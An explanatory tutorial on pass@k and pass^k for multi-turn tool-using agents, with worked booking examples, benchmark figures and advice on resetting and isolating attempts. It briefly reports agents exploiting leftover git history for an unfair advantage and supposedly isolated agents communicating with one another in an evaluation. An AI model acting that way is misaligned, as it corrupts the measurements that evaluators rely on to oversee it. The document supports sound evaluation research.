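# How to Compute and Read Pass@k for Multi-Turn Tool-Using Agents

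## Attempts, graders and the three scores

A tool-using AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by searching a database, running a program, writing to a customer or changing a record. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness, and any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together. The usual test is a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed rule for deciding success. An agent often succeeds on some attempts at the same task and fails on others, and researchers use three scores to describe this. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed.

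### Changing a booking

Suppose a customer writes to an airline to move her flight from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent calls a tool that looks up her booking and lists Thursday's flights. Two have seats, at different prices. The agent asks which one she wants, she picks the later flight, and the agent calls the tool that changes the reservation. Then it tells her she is booked.

The *task* is everything that stays the same between runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 business workflows. Each of its tasks has five parts: the starting state of the records, the user's goal, the tools, a simulated user, and a set of checks that the agent cannot see. The simulated user is a second language model that plays the customer and reveals some facts only when the agent asks for them. An agent that doesn't ask about the two flights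 can therefore put the customer on the wrong one, even if all its tool calls are valid.

A *turn* is one action by the agent and the response it gets. The lookup and its result make one turn, the question and the customer's reply make another, and the change to the reservation makes a third. An *attempt* is the whole run, from a fresh start to a verdict. Papers also call it a trial, a sample or a rollout, and the full record of its messages and tool calls is the *trajectory*. An agent that calls a tool again after an error is still on the same attempt, however many times it retries. The k in pass@k is the number of attempts, not the number of turns.

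The *grader* decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here it would open the database after the conversation and check that the reservation shows the later Thursday flight, that the fee is right and that no other customer's record has changed. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, likewise defines the outcome of a flight booking as whether a reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent's last message says the flight is booked. Li and colleagues require every check to pass, so an attempt with the right flight but the wrong fee fails.

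Checks inside an attempt are easy to confuse with attempts. An attempt that passes four checks out of ten is one failed attempt. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe evaluation code for coding agents that uses the number of unit tests as the number of attempts in the pass@k formula. This mistake makes the score depend on how many tests someone wrote.

Graders also make errors, which can affect all three scores because each relies on the grader to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page for a well-known set of airline tasks, reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Anthropic describes a case from that benchmark's successor in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the simulated customer a better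 result than the task's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

### One success rate, three scores

The symbol p stands for the true chance that one attempt by a given agent succeeds on a given task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it for a fixed agent configuration and a fixed grader. If the evaluator could repeat the booking task forever, p would be the share of attempts that the grader passed. Each attempt has a random result, but p is fixed. It is usually unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. The value of p depends on both the agent and the task. On a task meant to be hard, one agent may pass nine times in ten while another almost never does.

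Runs differ partly because the model draws its words from a probability distribution and the simulated customer phrases her replies differently each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely next word, which in theory makes every run identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each at temperature 0 and still got different results. They attribute the differences to rounding in the hardware, the way servers batch requests, and the environment. So p can be well away from 0 and 1 even at temperature 0.

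If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect another, all three scores can be calculated from p. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that all k succeed is p^k. A benchmark's score is the average of the corresponding probability over its tasks.

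| Score | Quantity averaged over tasks | One task with p = 0.7, k = 3 | Plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | p | 0.7 | How often does it work? |
| Pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 0.973 | Can it ever work within k tries? |
| Pass^k | p^k | 0.343 | Does it always work? |

Suppose the agent gets the booking task right with probability p = 0.7. It fails three times in a row with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so its pass@3, the probability of at least one success, is 0.973. Its pass^3, the probability of three successes in a row, is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. The difference, 0.63, is the probability of one or two successes out of three, which pass@3 counts as a success and pass^3 counts as a failure.

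The three scores are equal when k = 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises, which is why Bjarnason and colleagues treat them as an optimistic and a pessimistic bound around pass@1. The word "always" in the last row means only that all k attempts succeed. A task with p = 0.99 has a pass^3 of 0.97, but the chance of a hundred successes in a row is only about 0.37.

Milletarì and Kundu compute the score for each task first and then average the scores, because averaging the success rates first can change the result. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. One agent always solves the first and never the second, and another solves each of them half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first agent has a pass@3 of 0.5 and a pass^3 of 0.5, because repeating a task never changes its outcome. The second has a pass@3 of 0.875 and a pass^3 of 0.125. Putting the average success rate of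 0.5 into the formulas would give the second agent's scores for both agents.

### Where the scores came from

Pass@k began in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a description. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode into C++ programs. Its model proposed up to a hundred candidate translations for each line, and a search procedure tried combinations of them, starting with the most probable, compiling each program and running it on test cases. The paper reported the "success rate at B", the fraction of problems for which the system found an accepted program within B trials. The best method reached 44.7% within 100 trials, compared with about a quarter for the single most probable translation.

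The search never repeated a candidate in those trials, and in the improved versions it used compiler errors to choose the next one. The trials were therefore not attempts in the sense used above. No single p describes such a sequence, so 1 − (1 − p)^k does not apply to it.

The score took its present form two years later in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems. Each problem requires one short Python function and comes with an average of 7.7 unit tests. Chen and colleagues credited pass@k to Kulal and colleagues, but they drew their samples independently from the model. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. The paper shows three of the problems with Codex's success rate on each: 0.9, 0.17 and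 0.005. On the third, one sample has a 0.5% chance of being correct, while a hundred independent samples have about a 39% chance of including a correct function.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* counts a problem as solved if any of k samples passes the unit tests. It argues that programmers also try things, run the tests and fix what breaks, and that drawing many samples and keeping one that passes roughly approximates this process. The paper acknowledges that pass@k scores the best of k samples, as picked by an oracle that already knows the unit tests.

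Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is newer than pass@k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, proposed it in *τ-bench* (2024). In this benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, follows a written policy and uses the business's tools. An attempt can run to at most 30 actions, and the grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state that the task's designers marked as correct. Yao and colleagues considered pass@k suitable for work such as coding, where a developer can keep the one good result. But a service agent gets only one chance with each customer, so they wanted a score that falls when the agent is inconsistent.

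Sierra's announcement, *τ-Bench*, makes the broader complaint that earlier agent benchmarks reported average performance and did not measure reliability, although a deployed agent has to behave predictably over millions of conversations. It describes pass^8 as the chance that an agent resolves the same issue for eight different customers. This fits the benchmark, because the simulated customer rewords the same problem in each attempt. Newer benchmarks often report both pass@k and pass^k. For example, *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, reports pass@3 and pass^3 side by side and credits the first to Chen and colleagues and the second to Yao and colleagues.

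### When an attempt changes the records

In HumanEval, attempts are independent almost by default, because the model only has to return a function and each sample starts from the same prompt with no trace of the last one. The booking tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench take 8.8 actions on average and as many as 19, under a policy of 3,684 words, and the actions write to a database. Li and colleagues therefore reset the records before every attempt and give each attempt its own isolated session with the tools. If two attempts shared database rows or cached results, the flight might already be changed or the last seat gone when the second attempt looked it up, and the pass@k formula, which assumes independent attempts, would no longer apply.

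Jiang and colleagues' main objection to pass@k is cost. One run of a coding agent may take dozens of tool calls and a lot of time and money, and they argue that an engineer in production runs the agent once and needs it to work. This seems too strong as a general rule. A developer with a good test suite can let an agent try to fix a bug five times overnight and discard four patches, and Anthropic's guide accepts pass@k for tools where one success is enough. Their argument is much stronger for the airline, which can't discard a failed attempt so easily.

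*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents whose users revise their requests partway through, divides an agent's state into its context (the text and information it has gathered) and the changes it has made to the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by truncating the text, but it can only partly undo the outside changes, and some it can't undo at all. A wrong Python function is only context until somebody installs it, while a wrong booking changes the outside world as soon as the tool call goes through.

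Resetting the records between attempts affects pass@k and pass^k differently. Eight customers with the same problem have eight separate bookings, each in its original state, so the reset matches real use and pass^8 carries over reasonably well. Pass@3 carries over less well when one customer gets three tries, because a failed attempt can change her records. Suppose the first attempt moves her to the wrong Thursday flight and charges the fee. The second attempt starts from a changed booking and a charged card, which makes it a different task with a different p. It may even be impossible, since the policies in τ-bench allow some changes only once. If every failure left the booking beyond repair, the agent with p = 0.7 would still have a pass@3 of 0.973 on the benchmark, but the customer's chance of getting her flight within three tries would be 0.7.

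## What one attempt leaves out

Search agents don't have the airline's problem, because a wrong answer leaves the web unchanged and a second attempt starts from much the same place as the first. Search is therefore a good setting for studying what extra attempts add. Two papers on training search agents argue that pass@1 shows too little of what these agents can do.

### The case from search agents

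Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced ARPO, a method for training language models to use tools over many turns, in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*. They called pass@1 "insufficient to capture the model's potential for tool usage" because search tasks are dynamic and take several rounds of interaction, so they also measured pass@3 and pass@5. Their best agent was Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, trained with ARPO and given a search engine and a browser. They tested it on GAIA, which has general-assistant questions that require browsing and reasoning; Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions; and xbench-DeepSearch, which has questions in Chinese that require long searches. Another language model graded the answers.

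*Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Bao et al., October 2025) presents a successor method, AEPO, and makes the same argument in stronger words. It uses pass@3 and pass@5 to assess the model's "true problem-solving abilities".

| Benchmark (Qwen3-14B) | ARPO, pass@1 | ARPO, pass@5 | AEPO, pass@1 | AEPO, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 43.7% | 61.2% | 47.6% | 65.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.0% | 24.0% | 11.2% | 26.0% |
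| xbench-DeepSearch | 32% | 59% | 35% | 65% |

ARPO's GAIA scores correspond to 45 of 103 questions with one attempt and 63 with five. Allowing five attempts also more than doubled its score on Humanity's Last Exam.

The xbench row is harder to interpret. ARPO reports in a footnote that it switched to Chinese prompts for the pass@k analysis, and that this improved performance compared with the main results. The rise from 32% to 59% therefore reflects both more attempts and different prompts. AEPO's evaluation follows ARPO's closely, so its xbench figures may have the same problem.

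Both papers also credit their training methods for the rise from pass@1 to pass@5, but the evidence is thin. The ARPO graph shows two models, both trained with ARPO, and the AEPO graph compares AEPO with ARPO. Neither includes the untrained Qwen3-14B. Its pass@1 on GAIA was 19.4%, so training clearly helped on a single try, but its pass@5 could be almost anything above that. Pass@k rises with k for any agent, trained or not, that solves some questions only some of the time. Whether training raises pass@k at every k is a separate question. On GAIA, AEPO solved four more questions than ARPO at both pass@1 and pass@5, so the extra attempts added 18 questions for each.

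### What "understates" can mean

People who say pass@1 understates an agent could mean that it underestimates how often the agent succeeds on one try, that it hides tasks the agent can sometimes solve, or that a score from a single run is unreliable. These claims are often conflated, but only the one about hidden tasks is a reason to use pass@k.

An agent attempts ten tasks. It always solves three, solves each of another five with probability 0.2, and never solves the remaining two. Its pass@1 is (3 × 1 + 5 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.4.

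The score of 0.4 is a correct measure of success on one try. If someone runs the ten tasks repeatedly, the average share solved settles at 0.4. The estimate is therefore unbiased, or neither too high nor too low on average. Bjarnason and colleagues make the same point algebraically by showing that when k = 1, the usual pass@k estimator reduces to the mean of the single-run scores. Tool use and long conversations don't require an upward correction, because each task's p already reflects every bad search and misread page. For a user who asks once and acts on the answer, the agent works 40% of the time.

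But this agent can solve eight of the ten tasks, and pass@1 doesn't show that. A task with p = 0.2 adds only 0.2 to the pass@1 total but 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67 to the pass@5 total, so pass@5 is 0.64. This is presumably what Dong, Mao and colleagues mean by potential, and in this sense they're right. Their reason for it is less convincing, because the gap between pass@1 and pass@k can arise without several rounds of interaction, though these may widen it. Codex wrote each HumanEval function in one go, and a hundred samples still more than doubled its score.

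The phrase "true problem-solving abilities" in the AEPO paper is too strong. In the example, pass@5 is 0.64 and pass@20 is 0.79, and there's no reason to call either one the true figure. Somebody who asks the AEPO agent a GAIA question once and can't check the answer has a 47.6% chance of getting a correct one. The 65.0% pass@5 matters to somebody who can recognise a correct answer among five, or to a developer who wants to know which questions the agent can sometimes answer correctly.

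The score from a single run is also noisy. One pass through the ten tasks solves exactly three of them about 33% of the time, four about 41% of the time, and five or more about 26% of the time. A developer who runs the benchmark once may therefore publish 0.3 or 0.5 for an agent whose pass@1 is 0.4. Averaging more runs brings the score closer to 0.4, but the average doesn't show that eight tasks are solvable, however many runs it includes.

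Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how large this noise can be by running search agents 64 times on each GAIA question. They separated the variation due to some questions being harder than others from the variation between an agent's runs on the same question. On GAIA's hardest level, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 6.6% of questions correctly, and about 70% of the variation was between runs on the same question, so a single result from that agent is very weak evidence of how hard a question is for it. With GPT-5, accuracy was 44.2% and the between-run share fell to about 37%.

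Noise can also put agents in the wrong order. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents. Mehta then drew one run per question at random, ranked the models, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 29.3% of the draws, the ranking differed from the one based on all the runs. Such changes were more likely because the top two models were only 1.9 percentage points apart and the bottom two 1.5, but gaps of that size are common on leaderboards.

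### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing software

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these studies of repeated attempts, measuring both the noise in single runs and the tasks that a single run misses. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, in which the agent edits the code and unit tests determine whether it succeeded. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training on coding tasks) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses, a minimal one that the researchers wrote (nano-agent) and a fuller one (R2E-Gym), at both its recommended temperature and temperature 0. They ran each of these twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

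Each configuration was run ten times with the same setup, and its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9%, with single runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. A team that ran it once before changing the agent and once after could have reported a five-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

The spread at temperature 0 was about as wide. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, and in nano-agent the standard deviation between its runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Temperature can also change the average score. DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0, while Devstral-2 in the same harness scored about 64% at both temperatures. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to get repeatable results may measure a different p without making the results more repeatable.

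These figures allow a rough check of AEPO's 3.9-point lead over ARPO on GAIA. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks, and this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If GAIA's 103 questions varied about as much, the standard deviation would be around 3.3 points for one run and 4.7 points for the difference between two. The reported scores match whole numbers of questions at every level of difficulty, which is consistent with each coming from a single run, so the lead on GAIA alone could easily be luck. AEPO also beat ARPO on the other search benchmarks, which makes luck a poor explanation for its whole advantage.

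The ten runs also show how much a pass@1 score leaves out, even after averaging. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. On 500 tasks, this means the agent solved about 172 in a single run on average. Over five runs, it solved about 265 at least once, some 90 more than in a single run, but it solved only about 78 all five times, fewer than half of what it solved in a typical run.

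The gap varied a good deal between configurations. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three scores. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, 24.9 points, also came from Devstral-2, but in R2E-Gym at temperature 0, where its pass@1 was only 35.4%. Because the same model was among the steadiest agents in one harness and the most variable in another, it makes little sense to describe a model's variability without naming the harness.

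### How attempts drift apart

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. If two attempts differ by a single token, the model works from slightly different text from then on. This happens in plain written answers too, but when the model uses tools, some of its text becomes commands, so the difference can also change what the tools return.

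In the booking example, the agent might ask the lookup tool for Thursday flights in one attempt and Thursday morning flights in another. The first query returns two flights with seats, so the agent asks the customer which she wants. The second returns only one, so the agent has no reason to ask. The customer never mentions that she prefers the later flight, and the agent books the wrong one. Every step after the lookup was reasonable given what the agent had seen, but one extra word in the query led to a different conversation, different tool results and a different verdict.

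Bjarnason and colleagues found a real case of this in a task to change how Django, a popular web framework, loops over pages of results. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for the relevant class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. They then called the same tool with different arguments. The first run searched one file, whose location it had guessed correctly, and later inserted its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and fixed the problem. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, a 2026 study of 19 office-style tasks, also reports that two runs often call the same tools in the same order but with different arguments.

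One case can't show that the wording at token 94 caused the failure, because even from the same first search, the agent might have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Testing this would require restarting many runs from each of the two wordings and comparing the success rates. The broader measurement also can't show when the outcome is settled. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 with the recommended temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0, and across the study the first difference typically fell within the first 1% of the trajectory. Attempts can therefore diverge almost from the start, but many of these first differences must be harmless changes of phrase.

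Attempts can diverge again after each tool result. Dong, Mao and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's next-token choices, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens and low when it strongly favours one. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool result. It rose more after search results than after Python output, which they attributed to search results being long, informative text while Python mostly returned definite numbers. The tool result itself may also differ between attempts, for instance when a live search engine returns different pages. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that such small differences can make trajectories diverge even when the model's own choices are deterministic.

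Repeated attempts can also disagree because a task has many steps. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks in business software, gives an example. If a task has 12 parts, and the agent gets each right with probability 0.95 independently of the others, it gets all 12 right with probability 0.95^12, or about 0.54. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one part therefore completes the whole task only about half the time, and repeated attempts disagree most when the success rate is one half.

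Real mistakes aren't independent, as one of their own cases shows. Claude Opus 4.6 had to set up a client company in an accounting program. It entered the contact person's name along with the company's, and the program created a customer record for the person. The agent then attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to that record. A balance report later displayed both names and the expected amount, which the agent took as confirmation that its work was correct. The check for the company record was worth 1 point out of 33, but the agent lost 10 because four later checks depended on it.

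### When different paths end in the same place

Some forks don't change the outcome, since long tasks would otherwise be close to random. In Mehta's experiment, the tools searched a fixed set of documents, so the same query always returned the same result and all the variation came from the model. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model from Meta, had taken different actions across runs by the second step on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the path.

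Whether it determines success is much less clear. Llama got 71.7% right on the questions where its runs split early and 85.8% on the rest, but a hard question could cause both the early split and the wrong answer. Agreement at the second step predicted whether the majority answer was correct only at chance or slightly better, depending on the model. In a smaller test with 20 questions, raising Llama's temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average number of different action sequences in five runs from 2.3 to 3.3, while its accuracy stayed at 82%. Agents can evidently reach the same answer, right or wrong, through different actions.

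*ContractBench* (2026) gives a stronger counterexample. Its tasks include logging in to services whose access tokens change partway through. Across 25 models, 86.6% of model-task pairs had the same result in all three runs. Eight tasks produced most of the disagreement, typically ones where success depended on timing, and the other 25 tasks were almost deterministic. Three matching runs don't prove that p is 0 or 1, since a task with p = 0.9 gives three matching results 73% of the time. Still, a single attempt on a benchmark like this one leaves out far less than it does for DeepSWE-preview, and you can't reliably predict how much repeated runs will add just from knowing that a task is multi-turn.

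*SaaS-Bench* lies towards the other extreme. It has 106 tasks across 23 business applications, which the agent uses through a web browser, and most tasks take more than a hundred steps. Shi and colleagues restored the software to the same starting state before each run. On one task, which involved an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0% of the available points in one run, 21.4% in another and 67.9% in a third. In the 21.4% run, the agent finished part of the work in the personnel system and then stalled. In the 67.9% run, it completed that stage, recorded two expenses, failed to set up an event in a ticketing program, and still went on to the follow-up tasks.

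Shi and colleagues call the moments where runs separate "bifurcation points", such as deciding which application to open first, how to read an ambiguous form field, or whether to retry a failed action. They add that a limit on steps makes a bad choice harder to undo, because an agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough left to finish the task. Their explanation fits the runs they describe, but they illustrate it with two tasks and didn't test it by restarting runs from the supposed bifurcation points. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 80%, 70% and 10%, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 10% all three times, so some agents fail consistently even on long tasks.

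They also report that three attempts raised scores by roughly 8 percentage points over one attempt, averaged across four models. They label the result pass@3, but it differs from pass@3 as defined here because they took the best partial score among the three runs of each task, and a partial score can rise without the agent completing the task. Under their strict rule, which requires every check to pass, the best model completed only 3.8% of the tasks. On the grievance task, Claude Sonnet 4.6's best score in three runs was 67.9%, but all three attempts failed.

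## How to run repeated attempts

Shi and colleagues could compare three runs of the grievance task because they restored the software to the same state before each one. An evaluator who repeats attempts needs to keep the agent's configuration fixed, reset the environment before each attempt, isolate the attempts from one another, and record how each one ended. If any of these steps goes wrong, the attempts may no longer be independent or have the same success rate p.

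### Fixing the configuration

The configuration includes the model, harness, instructions, tools, and limits on turns, time, and memory. *Embodied Playground* (2026), a robotics benchmark, fixes the agent's code, instructions, tools, and budgets before the first attempt.

Some settings are easy to miss. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of which cloud provider a coding agent would choose if the prompt didn't name one. The test ran under a user called "azureuser", so the name of Microsoft's cloud service appeared in every file path the agent read. The agent chose Azure, and the testers couldn't tell whether the path had influenced it. Microsoft advises running attempts in containers (sealed-off software environments) with neutral path names. It also recommends recording the operating system and the versions of the model, harness and tools with each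 result.

Memory limits belong on that list too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment with one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap on computing resources than under the strictest limits.

Hosted services can change the software behind a model's name without notice, so an evaluator who uses them can't hold every condition constant. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran coding agents 584 times on one machine-learning task. They pinned each agent's version but reached the models through hosted services, so their measured variation includes any such changes. Running all the attempts within a few days reduces this risk, and recording the date of each one lets the evaluator check for a shift afterwards.

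### Resetting and isolating each attempt

Two attempts are independent if, once you know p, knowing the result of one doesn't help you predict the result of the other. Two attempts at a hard task will usually both fail even if they are independent, because p is low. Attempts are not independent if something carries over from one to another, or if the same accident affects both.

Each attempt needs its own copy of the records, a new conversation and an empty workspace. *Embodied Playground* also clears the agent's memory and caches between attempts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gave every run its own container, with no network access except to the model. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a log of code changes, left over from earlier attempts. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated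 agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p = 0.5 and makes two attempts. If the attempts are independent, pass@2, the chance of at least one success, is 0.75. The table gives pass@2 when the attempts are not independent because they share something.

| What the attempts share | Assumed effect | Chance of at least one success |
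|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Independent attempts | 0.75 |
| Database rows | A failed first attempt cancels the booking, so the second can't succeed | 0.50 |
| Cached searches | Both attempts get the same search results, which are good enough half the time | 0.50 |
| Saved memory | Notes from a failed first attempt raise the second's chance to 0.8 | 0.90 |
| A changing website, both attempts on one day | p is 0.8 on half of the days and 0.2 on the others | 0.66 |
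| A changing website, one attempt on each kind of day | The same website | 0.84 |

The cache is the hardest of these to notice because pass@1 stays at 0.5. Pass@2 falls from 0.75 to 0.5 and pass^2 rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the agent looks less capable over two tries and more consistent than it is. A memory shortage that crashes several attempts at once has a similar effect.

Shared database rows can also push the score up. If the first attempt made the right change and nobody reset the records, a grader that checks only the final state will pass a second attempt that did nothing.

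Saved memory doesn't always help either. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, gave agents plans based on their own earlier runs of the same task. GPT-5's success rate rose from 68.1% to 71.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 73.1% to 71.3%. An agent that keeps its notes between attempts may be a good product, but its p changes between the first attempt and the fifth.

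### What should vary between attempts

Attempts still differ after a full reset because of the model's sampling, the simulated user's wording and the inference software. Tool response times also vary, so a slow call may time out in one attempt but not another.

How much of this variation to keep depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who wants to predict what customers will experience should let all of it vary as it would in real use. Li and colleagues ran their simulated user at a temperature of 0.3, so its wording changed from one attempt to the next. Their scores therefore measure how well an agent handles different conversations about the same request.

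When comparing two agents, the model's sampling should still vary, but both agents should face the same simulated user and run on the same machines at similar hours. In their main experiments, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had every machine run every combination of agent and model, so a slow machine couldn't put only one combination at a disadvantage. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its model service slows down in heavy traffic, though it hasn't measured the effect. To trace the cause of a single failure, it is better to replay the recorded tool results and user messages up to the suspect step and let only the model vary from there.

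The task has to stay the same across attempts. *Embodied Playground* tests a launcher with springs of four different stiffnesses, and it counts these as four starting conditions, separately from the number of attempts. If an agent always succeeds with the softest spring and never with the other three, treating the four conditions as four attempts at one task would give it a pass@4 of 1 and hide the three failures.

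### How repeatability changes with the setting

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured the effect of changing these conditions. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, and ran each task three times in each setting. Pass^3 is the share of tasks the agent solved all three times.

| Agent | Setting | Pass@1 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Usual sampling | 32.9% | 22.2% |
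| Qwen3-VL-8B | Deterministic | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| OpenCUA | Usual sampling | 22.6% | 12.5% |
| OpenCUA | Deterministic | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original screens | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cosmetic changes | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | Original instructions | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5 | Clarified instructions | 68.1% | 57.6% |

In the deterministic setting, each model ran at temperature 0 on inference software designed to give the same output regardless of how the server batches requests. This made OpenCUA more repeatable and Qwen less so. Pass^3 stayed well below pass@1 for both, so something other than sampling must have caused some of the variation. The desktop is a likely cause, since the agent gets a different screenshot if a window opens a moment late.

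Rewriting each request to spell out what the grading script would check made the largest difference for GPT-5. One task asked the agent to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet, using Google Scholar. No attempt succeeded with the original wording, but all did once the request named the file, the web page and the columns to fill in. Some of the agent's apparent unreliability therefore came from having to guess what the script would check. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose pass@1 rose by 2.9 points.

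Rewriting a request to make it clearer creates a different task with a different p, so an evaluator shouldn't pool attempts from before and after the rewrite. If real customers write vague requests, the evaluation should keep the vague version and give the agent someone to ask for clarification.

### When the simulated user is wrong

A simulated user can make mistakes. It might invent an order number, or accept the earlier flight when its script specifies the later one. The agent then acts on false information, and the grader marks the attempt as a failure.

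Random mistakes of this kind lower pass^k the most. Suppose the simulated user ruins 5% of conversations, whatever the agent does. An agent that never makes a mistake would have a pass@1 of 0.95 and a pass@20 of almost 1, but a pass^20 of only 0.95^20, or about 0.36. A mistake in the script itself, however, can make every attempt fail, which would make pass@k zero for any k. A simulated user that volunteers facts before the agent asks for them makes the task easier and raises pass@1, pass@k and pass^k.

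Li and colleagues checked how often their simulated user made errors. Two language models judged 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% as containing an important unsupported claim or a contradiction. Two people then reviewed a sample of the replies. They confirmed only about half of the flagged ones but agreed with the judges on all 60 of the cleared ones, so the true rate is probably closer to 3% than 6%.

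The average combines very different rates for different agents. The judges flagged 0.4% of the simulated user's replies in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2. Nobody checked these rates by hand, and the audit didn't establish why they differ. Some agents may ask for more details that aren't in the script, which gives the simulated user more chances to invent something. Using the same simulated user for every agent therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment. An evaluator should read a sample of replies for each agent, preferably without knowing which attempts passed.

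### Choosing a temperature

Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that the best temperature for Codex rose with k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature gives more varied answers, which helps over a hundred attempts because near-copies of the same answer add little. With only one attempt, it is best to stay close to the most likely answer.

A similar trade-off appears in diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text in any order. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that filling in the words the model was most confident about first improved pass@1 on maths and coding problems, but pass@k soon levelled off. The paper also proved that this rule limits variety. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 that must be at least 95% confident in each word effectively chooses between about two options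 per step. The paper's sampling method improved the trade-off, so some of the loss comes from the way the model samples.

The evidence on agents is more mixed. DeepSWE-preview did much better at temperature 1.0 than at 0, even on a single attempt. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the configuration that gained the most from five attempts ran at temperature 0. Each experiment compared only two temperatures, and an agent's tools add variety that Codex didn't have. It is still unclear whether the best temperature for today's agents rises with k.

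Many evaluators can't choose the temperature. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had to run GPT-5 at a temperature of 1, and Li and colleagues couldn't set one for OpenAI's o3-pro. For those who can choose, the sensible default is the temperature the deployed agent will use. An evaluator who tries several should report a separate curve for each. A curve that takes the best temperature at every k combines results from different agents, so no user could get both its pass@1 and its pass@100 from one configuration.

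### How many attempts to record

The number of recorded attempts, n, must be at least k and preferably larger. With n = k = 5, each task gives a single group of five attempts, so its estimated pass@5 is either 0 or 1. With ten attempts, the evaluator can average over all 252 ways of choosing five of them.

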